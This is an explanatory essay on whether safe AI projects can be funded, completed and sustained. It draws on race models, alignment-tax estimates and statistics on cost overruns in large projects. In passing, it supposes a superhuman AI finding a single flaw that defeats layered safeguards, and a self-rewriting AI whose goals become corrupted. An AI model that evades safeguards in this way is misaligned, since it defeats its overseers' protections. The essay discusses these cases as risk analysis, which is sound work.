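# Can a Safe AI Project Be Funded, Finished and Kept Running? The Feasibility Objection and the Record of Large Engineering Programmes

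## What a safe AI project needs in order to succeed

A safe AI project is an organised effort to build an advanced AI system whose safety is designed in and tested before anyone uses it. The most capable general-purpose systems, usually called frontier AI, now write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, but the methods for keeping them reliable and honest remain imperfect. Researchers disagree about whether any particular safe design would work. The feasibility objection is the separate claim that even if somebody knew, in outline, how to build advanced AI safely, nobody would pay for the work, finish it and maintain the result, or at least not in time.

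### Four requirements

The feasibility objection combines several claims that can be true or false separately. A safe AI project needs initial funding, and it needs to produce a working system that has passed its tests. It may need to do this before less careful rivals release something comparable. It also needs to keep running after launch, which requires continued funding for computing, staff and new testing.

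Particle physics supplies examples for the first two. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has proposed a $19 billion accelerator called the Future Circular Collider. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) reports that the scientific case is settled but the funding is not. The Superconducting Super Collider in Texas was funded, but the US Congress cancelled it in 1993, with about $2 billion spent and the machine unfinished.

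A 2013 critique of the Singularity Institute's plan for safe AI centred on the race against less careful rivals. This race is harder to illustrate, because finishing first matters more in some situations than in others. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates competition on performance, on cost and on date. In one of its scenarios, the first sufficiently capable system improves so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project then loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. In another scenario, AI spreads through the economy over several decades, and the date hardly matters, but a system that costs more or works less well loses ground year after year. Kokotajlo offers these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts.

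Arriving early may not be enough for a safe AI project to succeed. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives the example of DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and won more users. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

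As for continued operation, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to build human-level AI, cites reports that major AI laboratories have shut down their safety teams. A closure alone does not prove that the work stopped, since the company may have moved it elsewhere. Leike expects more capable models to outgrow, at some point, the techniques that made their predecessors safe. If he is right, keeping a safe system going requires new research as well as paying to operate it.

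### Three kinds of safe AI project

People use "safe AI project" to mean three different things: a separate organisation that builds a new kind of system, safety work inside a commercial developer, and a publicly funded or international laboratory.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor and restrain other AI systems that act on their own. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it (LawZero, 2026), though headlines left out the "up to". *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money is for a larger research team, a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada with two data centre companies. LawZero has to buy nearly everything an AI developer needs,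 and it has no established product whose sales would pay for it.

Safety work inside a commercial developer starts from a model that the company is building anyway. The clearest early figures for the extra computing come from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI retrained the language model GPT-3 to do what users ask, producing InstructGPT. The original training of GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day. Retraining it on examples written by people took 4.9, and further training on people's ratings of its answers took 60. Together, these two stages used less than 2 per cent as much computing as the original training.

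Computing was only part of the cost. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT cost between 5 and 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3, once the software, the researchers' time and the people who wrote and rated answers are included. Users preferred a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original with 175 billion. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to do this work whether or not anybody called it safety, and more detailed accounts would not settle whether to classify the spending as safety spending.

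The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a very recent example of a publicly funded laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives initial funding of over €1 billion, with a start in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory's announced purpose is European independence from American and Chinese suppliers. EFAI shows how governments might set up and pay for a large AI laboratory, but whether it becomes a safe AI project in the sense used here depends on what it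 builds.

The costs of these three differ mainly because of who pays the fixed cost of training a model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reports that training one frontier model often costs more than $100 million, after which each additional page of text costs almost nothing. A safety team inside a company adds its expenses to a fixed cost that customers and investors already cover. A separate organisation with a new design has to raise that money itself, unless it can build on somebody else's model. A public laboratory can receive part of its computing in kind, so its cash budget understates what it uses, but it also needs several governments to agree and keep agreeing through elections and budget rounds. InstructGPT's 2 per cent covers only an addition to an existing model, so it is not comparable with LawZero's C$300 million, which is for a whole project.

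The categories also overlap. LawZero receives some public funding, but it belongs with the separate organisations because it sets its own research programme around one new type of system.

### Terms for cost, failure and proof

Cost overrun is actual cost minus budgeted cost, as a percentage of the budget. The arithmetic is trivial and the choice of budget is not, because a large project has several budgets in the course of its life. Take an invented laboratory that ends up costing €600 million:

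| Budget used as the baseline | Amount | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| First public commitment, after which stopping was no longer realistic | €300 million | 100% |
| Formal decision to build | €400 million | 50% |
| Signing of the main contracts | €500 million | 20% |

All three percentages are correct. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) uses the budget at the formal decision to build, to test whether the people who approved a project had accurate information. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui object that this baseline inflates the overrun, and prefer the budget at contracting. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the contract budget is right for judging contractors but useless for judging a decision made before it existed. The feasibility objection concerns what funders take on when they approve a project, so the budget at the decision to build seems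 the better baseline. The budget and the actual spending must also cover the same items at the same price level. Comparing EFAI's total spending with only the €800 million of private commitments, for example, would wrongly count spending from the rest of the initial funding as an overrun.

Abandonment means stopping a programme after substantial spending but before it delivers its main product. It is a different failure from overrun and may be missing from overrun figures, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues define actual cost as the cost at completion, and an abandoned project is never completed. Both failures are bad for funders, but a project that finishes at ten times its budget still gives them a working machine, which an abandoned project does not, even if it spent only a modest sum.

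Optimism bias is the tendency of planners to sincerely underestimate cost, time and difficulty. It differs from strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters quote a low figure because a true one would get the proposal rejected. Flyvbjerg and colleagues regard behavioural bias as the root cause of overruns, while other researchers give more weight to changes of scope and to complexity. Novelty probably makes optimism worse. Saïd Business School's *How large are megaprojects* observes that leaders of pioneering projects tend to think they have little to learn from other projects, and the builders of an entirely new kind of AI could easily think the same.

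The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra money or time a developer spends, or the performance it gives up, to make an AI system safe. The *alignment tax* entry in the reference pages of the online forum LessWrong describes two extremes. At one, there is no tax, so a developer has no reason to release an unsafe system. At the other, the tax is so high that the safe system is useless. The entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two ways of dealing with the cases in between: persuading developers to pay the tax, or finding methods that lower it.

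Leike divides the tax into three parts, which correspond fairly closely to Kokotajlo's three kinds of competition. Development taxes are the researchers, computing and human feedback that go into making the model safe. Time-to-deployment taxes are the delay; for GPT-3 the work took about nine months, and with the tools already in place OpenAI could later do it in three. Performance taxes are whatever the safer model does worse, and Leike proposes to measure them by the extra computing it needs to catch up. If the safer model matches the other only when it makes two attempts at every task and keeps the better one, it uses twice the computing, a tax of 100 per cent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent. (That holds if the four come on top of a failed first try. If the first try is one of the four, the extra computing is 30 per cent.)

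How much a percentage tax matters depends on what it is a percentage of. Leike imagines AI systems that do safety research on the next generation of AI, at a cost of 1 per cent of that generation's development budget. A tax of 1,000 per cent on this research would raise its cost to 11 per cent of the budget, which a developer might well accept. If the tax fell on a product sold in a competitive market, Leike thinks even 10 per cent could be prohibitive.

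The alignment tax can also be negative. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared training a model on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers with rewarding each sound step of the reasoning. Rewarding the steps is easier for people to check and produced better results, although the paper leaves open whether this holds outside mathematics. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which considers AI systems designed to follow the law, calls such a case an "alignment subsidy". It treats the effect of legal alignment on performance as an open empirical question, and notes that legal alignment could impose technical, financial and procedural burdens.

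Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. The proof covers only what the specification states, and it holds for the physical machine only if the assumptions about that machine are true. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the "rowhammer" attack. One could prove from a circuit diagram that a program cannot alter a certain memory cell, but the program can still change it by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically. The book argues that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, but its website does not call for a proof of safety, which it describes as probably impossible even in principle.

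A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It may contain proofs, but it may also rest on tests and engineering judgement. In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical framework for Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents that framework as a formal safety case. The standard of safety a project adopts will greatly affect its budget.

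### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal arguments about AI races use assumptions about what developers want and stand to lose to derive how rational developers would behave. They can show that, under those assumptions, a careful project would lose even if everyone involved understood the danger. The mathematics cannot establish whether real companies and governments fit the assumptions.

Statistics on past projects provide base rates for completion. Saïd Business School, for example, reports that 2.8 per cent of 3,022 projects came in both on budget and on time. These figures are much less useful for judging whether a project will get initial funding, because a project normally enters such a dataset only after somebody has agreed to pay for it. The samples are also not random. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collect every project with reliable data, and they point out that well-run projects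 keep better records while managers of bad ones have reasons to withhold theirs, so the true overruns are probably larger. It is also hard to decide which past projects an AI project resembles. A railway has a known design, which a software programme often lacks, and most railways do not become obsolete during construction.

Histories of single programmes can show how funders kept paying, or why they stopped. One expensive programme that governments finished and then ran for decades refutes the claim that this never happens. It is little evidence of how often it happens, and the published histories may not be representative because historians tend to write about triumphs and disasters. The record of safety-critical engineering, in fields such as aviation, shows what rigorous testing and proof have cost where engineers could write down what the system must do. Writing down what an AI system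 must do in open-ended conversations is a large part of the problem.

Earlier AI programmes are closer in subject, but few were large and they used different technology. Present-day safe AI projects are closer still, but LawZero is only about eighteen months old and EFAI has yet to open, so they provide some evidence about initial funding and none yet about decades of operation. Commercial companies' spending shows what developers pay for safety when rivals are close behind, though, as with InstructGPT, it is hard to decide which spending counts as safety spending. Cost estimates for AI projects will show how accurate the estimators are once they can be compared with actual costs.

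## The argument that a carefully designed AI will lose to a careless one

The feasibility objection predates frontier AI. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay about his earlier willingness to build AI before he knew how to make it safe. He was a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that aimed to build advanced AI safely. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments. He understood Yudkowsky to want an extremely robust safety solution before anyone started building. Legg expected that solution to take longer than the first powerful AI, so he thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to be first. He also thought that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things.

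A fuller version appeared on LessWrong in January 2013 as *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, which Kaj Sotala co-wrote. The institute's plan, as the post describes it, was to develop a complete theory of safe AI and then to build a working system from it before anyone else built one. The case against the plan has four premises, of which the post leaves the third mostly implicit:

- **Careful work is slower.** A team that derives its design from theory gives up the messy, imperfect techniques that other teams use freely.
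- **Careless teams will keep going.** Projects such as OpenCog, an early attempt at general AI that combined many different techniques, would continue whatever the institute did.
- **The first system settles the outcome.** A safe system that arrives second comes too late to matter.
- **Implementation breaks the proof.** A real system needs shortcuts that the theory does not cover, and the proof itself may contain a mistake.

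The provably safe design will therefore probably lose, and if it wins, it will no longer be provably safe. Sotala and his co-author wanted the institute to keep going, but to put some effort into imperfect safety measures for the imperfect systems that other people were building. They made an exception for the case where the first advanced AI was certain to improve itself explosively soon after its creation. Stopgaps would then fail, and the theory would be worth pursuing even if it was unlikely to succeed.

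People at the institute disagreed about whether a careful project was likely to finish first. Some had told the authors that safety research forces a team to settle basic design questions early, which would speed up development. Another answered in the comments that nobody should expect the institute's design to have a lead: "It probably won't." At the time there was little evidence either way. Since then, the most capable systems have come from companies that train very large neural networks without the kind of theory the institute wanted, which supports the premise that less careful projects move faster.

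### Which project gets its money first

Critics have made a similar argument about funding. If funding for AI grows gradually, it will be enough for a project with few safeguards before it is enough for one with many. The careless project then starts earlier, and it also works faster because it has fewer constraints.

In one online discussion, a commenter imagined that researchers prove a theory of safe AI in 2050 and everybody accepts it by 2070. Several governments can afford an AI without the safeguards in 2090, but a safe one only in 2120. For thirty years, each government has to refrain from building the cheaper version and trust the others to do the same, even though any government that built it might gain permanent control of the world. Another commenter replied that if the danger were proven, building the unsafe version would kill its builders along with everyone else, and anyone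 clever enough to build it would know that. But a proof that one design is safe does not show that every other design is deadly. And an AI that is safe for its builders may still be bad for everybody else, so governments could rush even if they all used safe designs.

The funding order matters more when the safety tax is larger. If AI developers' budgets double every year, a safe version that costs 2 per cent more than the careless one becomes affordable about ten days later. If it costs ten times as much, the wait is a little over three years. The argument is therefore much stronger against a separate organisation with an expensive new design than against additions like the retraining of InstructGPT.

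### A 10 per cent chance against a 40 per cent chance

Sotala and his co-author illustrated their preference with numbers. The theory might have a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety (0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10). They would rather have a 40 per cent chance of achieving a measure that offers only a 40 per cent promise of safety (0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16).

Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many ideas whose inventors gave them a 40 per cent chance of working, and that he knew the real chance was zero. If the measure's true promise is 1 per cent, its total falls to 0.004 and the theory is 25 times better. The two options are equal when the promise is 25 per cent, so the disagreement is about whether a typical imperfect measure's promise is above or below that figure.

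He gave such a low figure because he had in mind an AI that rewrites itself. He imagined a billion rewrites, each of which might carry a small, independent chance of corrupting the system's goals. If that chance is one in a billion, the probability that the goals survive every rewrite is about 37 per cent. If it is one in a hundred million, the probability falls to about one in 22,000. A designer would then need a method that removes the risk from each rewrite, because lowering it would not be enough.

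Several commenters attacked the assumption that each rewrite's risk of failure is independent of the others. A given flaw is either in the design or absent from it, so ten rewrites without a failure are some evidence that it is absent. Later versions might also find and repair earlier mistakes, although one can hardly count on an AI to find a bug in the code it uses to judge its own changes. Yudkowsky's argument seems strong for a system that rewrites itself a billion times without supervision, but it is weaker where developers train each new model themselves and can test it before release.

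The comparison of 0.10 with 0.16 also leaves out the race. The theory helps only if the careful team finishes in time, whereas a stopgap can be given to whichever team is ahead. If the careful team has one chance in four of finishing first, the theory's 0.10 becomes 0.025, and the stopgap needs a promise of only about 6 per cent to match it. But a team that does not care about safety may refuse the stopgap, as another commenter pointed out. If half of the likely winners refuse it, the stopgap's 0.16 becomes 0.08.

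### How much safety racing teams would choose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

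A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds ε of risk in the one in *n* races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five.

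If teams know only their own capability, each sets its safety at its capability divided by (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. If everybody knows everything, the leader's safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
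| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk rises with enmity in every column, and it usually rises with the number of teams too. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which adding teams can lower the risk because skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a larger field is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

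Knowledge is harmful in this model because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. That result may not hold in other models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh found in a two-firm model that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

The model supports the feasibility objection less than its title suggests. When teams know their own capabilities, the most capable team always wins. If they don't know their rivals' capabilities, the winner is also at least as careful as any other team in equilibrium, because safety rises with capability. Every team, including the winner, is still less careful than it would be without rivals.

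The objection arises only if one team refuses to compromise. Suppose two teams have μ = 1, full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, and one insists on *s* = 1 while the other stays at 0.5. The uncompromising team wins only one race in eight. Even so, the chance that the race ends without a disaster rises from 50 to about 56 per cent, because the risk is no higher in the other seven.

### When racing is rational

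*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a stronger argument for pessimism. An AI catastrophe would hurt both sides, whichever of them caused it, so holding back doesn't protect a country from its rival's mistakes. The country faces the same catastrophe whether it goes first or lets its rival go first, so the catastrophe cancels out when it compares the two options.

This holds only if the rival will go ahead anyway. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, shows why in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In her example, building AI costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both sides lose 10 units in a disaster instead. The expected results for one side are:

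| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

With the same payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the rival does if the risk of disaster is below 45 per cent, and holding back is better if the risk is above 90 per cent. Between those levels, each side does best by copying the other. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building. If the loss from a disaster is 100 units, building against a rival who holds back is the better choice only when the risk is below about 8 per cent. But if the rival builds, the threshold stays at 90 per cent however large the loss, because the disaster cancels out as in the pessimistic argument. Each side's best choice therefore depends heavily on what it believes about the other.

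In other recent models, the result also depends on the size of the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, but a permanent joint slowdown from an equal position is not. Faster safety research does not remove the racing equilibrium, even if safety advances almost as quickly as the firms can develop AI.

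*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between a moratorium and a race. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. In a simplified case, a country that races against a pausing rival is certain to win and gets 0.85. If two equally matched countries both pause, each expects 1 − W/2. Racing is then tempting only if W is above 0.3, so a country that expects to do fairly well as runner-up has a selfish reason to prefer the moratorium.

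Those who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that description, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, brings smaller benefits than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence about how people behave. Researchers in Brussels had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. The participants' taste for risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices; early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. A laboratory game leaves out boards, regulators and customers, but the finding fits the claim that competition can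 make fairly cautious people careless.

### Replies that deny a premise

One reply from software engineering is that careful work is no slower, because verification is part of getting an AI to work at all. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. Nobody can therefore count on being able to check that a finished, arbitrarily complicated AI is safe. Theory alone is not enough either. The computing pioneers Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace could never have deduced Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in modern processors, by thinking about computers in general. Programmers get reliable software by designing, implementing and verifying it together, so that they understand at each stage why it works.

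The theorem proves less than this. It also rules out a procedure that decides whether any given program adds two numbers, yet people build calculators without difficulty because they need only one program that they understand. The argument also came with a prediction that training a single very large neural network would produce nothing remarkable. Frontier AI has shown that prediction to be wrong, which removes much of the reason to think that careless teams would get stuck.

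A more serious objection is that building and checking in rounds works only if the builders survive their failures. Suppose a slow, theoretical approach has a 1 per cent chance of working and does no harm in the meantime. A faster approach has a 10 per cent chance if the team completes it, but a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone first, so its overall chance of success is only 0.5 per cent. The reply's defender put the chance for pure theory at zero, which would make the faster approach more likely to succeed. Both sides accepted, however, that a team should not build a full superhuman AI as one of its practice rounds. A workable compromise is for teams to learn from weaker systems, provided that the lessons still apply to stronger ones.

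The premise that implementation breaks the proof matters only if the project promised a proof. Yudkowsky told his critics in 2013 that he was trying to avoid the errors that make failure certain, not to achieve perfect safety. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, says that even if a proof were possible, it probably would not be worth the cost, and that society should take justified risks. Without a promised proof, shortcuts in implementation are ordinary engineering problems, and a project can add layers of protection. Two layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time will both fail 1 per cent of the time if their failures are independent. If a single flaw defeats both, they will fail together 10 per cent of the time, and some commenters expected a superhuman AI to find such a flaw.

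Other commenters thought a proof might be feasible if the program were small enough. They pointed to a prototype that reproduced much of what a desktop computer system does in about 20,000 lines of code instead of 200 million. But its designers already knew from decades of experience what such a system had to do. Dropping the demand for proof also does not make the careful project fast. The website's position is that scientists are nowhere near ready to build superhuman AI safely, which implies a long delay.

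It therefore matters whether anyone can slow the rivals down, because the argument assumes that careless teams will keep going. Grace lists valuable technologies that societies have held back out of caution, including nuclear power, human cloning and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Commercial pressure can also be weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. These are imperfect precedents, because none involved companies spending on the scale of today's AI developers. But a careful project only needs its rivals to lose about as much time as its own extra work takes.

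On the pessimists' assumptions, slowing rivals would help a great deal. If careless teams finish first 99 per cent of the time and their systems are almost never safe, the chance of a good outcome is about 1 per cent. A campaign with a 5 per cent chance of delaying everybody long enough would raise the chance of a good outcome to nearly 6 per cent, assuming that the careful design works.

Grace also answers the premise that the first system settles the outcome. In one of her models, a developer competes with a rival who does no safety work. The developer has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it does none either, and no chance if it puts everything into safety, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival's system. With her other assumptions, including a 7 per cent chance that an unsafe AI causes doom, the developer should put everything into safety and accept defeat. A careful project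 can therefore lose the race and still achieve its purpose if the winner uses its results.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay rejects judging an AI project by comparison with its rivals. The best available project could still kill everyone, he wrote, because being better than the others does not make it safe. One of his readers made the same point to Legg, arguing that there is no reason to carry out a plan faster until it would lead to a good outcome. This is a good reason for a team not to build something unsafe, but it does not stop other teams from doing so.

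### Multiplying the four requirements

A sceptic might also express the objection as a calculation, giving the project a 60 per cent chance of initial funding, 50 per cent of producing a working system, 40 per cent of finishing ahead of rivals and 70 per cent of staying in operation. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance of completing all four is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.084, or about 8 per cent.

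Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns against this kind of reasoning. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each, and so about 2 per cent overall. By late March Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 75 per cent. Trump went on to win the nomination.

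Arbital traces such failures to several habits. People do not revise their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have gone well. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue about AI risk, gives the example of an event with a true probability of 90 per cent. If somebody splits it into 24 steps and gives each one 95 per cent, the product is only 29 per cent. Each step would need about 99.6 per cent to give the right answer. The dialogue applies the same criticism to pessimists about AI safety, who sometimes list two dozen things that must all go right.

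The rule of multiplication is correct, however, and there are good reasons to use it. Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky had cited as a bad example, argued in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that writing down the steps helps people notice what could go wrong with a plan. Businesses routinely estimate sales this way, from the share of customers who complete each step of a purchase. Intuition can also make success seem too likely. Psychologists offered people a choice between an even bet and a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 per cent red. Most preferred the marble bet, although its chance of winning was only 48 per cent.

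The sceptic's list has only four steps, so the guesses in it are a bigger problem for the 8 per cent estimate than its length. A project that has won funding has probably convinced competent people, so its chance of finishing might be 70 per cent. If there is an even chance that the race does not matter, and a 60 per cent chance of winning if it does, the third figure becomes 80 per cent. A project that has come this far might have a 90 per cent chance of being kept running. The product is now about 30 per cent, nearly four times as high, and none of the new guesses is obviously less reasonable than the old ones. The chance of finishing, at least, can be estimated from the records of past projects rather than guessed.

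## What statistics on thousands of projects show

Many of the largest datasets on project performance come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, who began comparing budgets with final costs in the 1990s. Software projects are the closest match in his data for an AI project. Most of them keep to their budgets, but a minority overrun by more than projects of almost any other kind.

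### Software projects

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared budgets with results for 1,471 information technology (IT) projects. The projects cost $167 million on average, and 92 per cent belonged to public agencies. The average cost overrun was 27 per cent, but one project in six overran its budget by 200 per cent on average and took almost 70 per cent longer than planned. Those projects alone add about 33 percentage points to the average overrun, so the rest must have cost about 8 per cent less than budgeted on average.

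One of their examples is the clothing company Levi Strauss, which decided in 2003 to replace its computer systems for less than $5 million. Walmart, a major customer, then required the new system to connect to its own. During the switchover Levi Strauss could not fill orders and closed its three American distribution centres for a week. In 2008 it took a $192.5 million charge against its earnings. Such a charge can include damage to the rest of the business, which is not counted in a project's cost overrun.

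Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found a similar pattern in public-sector IT. The typical project had no cost overrun but took 24 per cent longer than expected. However, 18 per cent of projects went over budget by more than 25 per cent. If costs followed a bell curve, nearly 99 projects in 100 would finish between 30 per cent below budget and 25 per cent above it. Each extra year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk.

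*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study. It covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from American federal agencies, obtained through freedom of information requests, and the rest from companies. Both the budget and the final cost were available for 4,677 projects. The median project finished on budget, and underruns were about as common as overruns, but the average project cost 1.8 times its budget. The largest overrun relative to budget was on a small piece of customisation that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That project alone raises the sample's average overrun by about six percentage points.

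Most of these projects were tiny by the standards of frontier AI, with a median budget of $700,000. Extreme overruns followed much the same pattern in the sample's small, medium and large projects. But the largest budget was about $594 million, so applying this result to a project that costs billions is an extrapolation.

### Software compared with reactors, roads and solar farms

Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2024), in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, compared 25 types of project in Oxford's database. The table gives eleven of them, with inflation removed:

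| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun | On or under budget | More than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% | 48% |
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Dams | 334 | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 9% | 42% |
| Defence | 132 | 49% | 49% | 18% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
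| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Wind power | 82 | 13% | 45% | 7% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

IT projects keep to their budgets about as often as solar farms do, but their mean overrun is slightly higher than that of dams because a minority of them go far over budget. Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes *How Big Things Get Done*, a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, on the projects in the last column, which went more than 50 per cent over budget. Their average overrun was 447 per cent for IT and 204 per cent for nuclear power. Without them, IT projects averaged about 9 per cent under budget, and nuclear plants, almost all of which overrun, averaged about 17 per cent over.

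Averages can mislead for nuclear plants too. A technical annex published by Britain's National Infrastructure Commission covers 128 pressurised-water reactors, the most common type. Their mean overrun was 95 per cent and their median 47 per cent.

Oxford's database and a study from Boston University both provide evidence that some technologies are much easier to budget for than others. The Boston University researchers compiled data on 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024, and they also found that wind and solar carry less construction risk and are less likely to be delayed.

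### Why the average may never settle

A bell curve makes extreme overruns practically impossible, so researchers describe them with a power law. Let *x* be a project's final cost divided by its budget, and let *x₀* be the threshold at which the tail of extreme cases begins. For a project that is already in the tail, the chance of reaching at least *x* is

(*x* / *x₀*)^(−α)

where α is the tail exponent. At α = 2, the chance of going at least ten times beyond the threshold is 10^(−2), or 1 per cent. At α = 0.92, it is about 12 per cent. If the tail began at twice the budget, these would be the chances of costing at least twenty times the budget.

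Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026) compared 23 types of project in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* and found that only IT had an α of 1 or less. Aaron Percival, who summarised the paper in his newsletter, gives the α for IT as 0.92 and reports that the sample contained 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT.

If α is 1 or less, the tail has no finite average. Dividing the tail into bands, each ten times further out than the one before, shows why. At α = 2, each band contains a hundredth as many projects as the previous band, with cost ratios ten times as high. It therefore adds a tenth as much to the average, and the total settles at twice the threshold. At α = 1, each band contains a tenth as many projects as the previous one, so every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. At α = 0.92, each band adds about 20 per cent more than the one before.

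A finite list of projects still has an average, which the table gives. But if the power law holds, that average will tend to rise as the list gets longer, because a longer list is more likely to include a worse disaster. Past results are therefore a poor guide to the average of future ones.

There are reasons not to take the infinite average literally. Funders eventually run out of money or give up, so a project's cost has an upper limit. Crossing α = 1 also changes little in practice. At α = 1.08, the chance of going ten times beyond the threshold is 8 per cent instead of 12.

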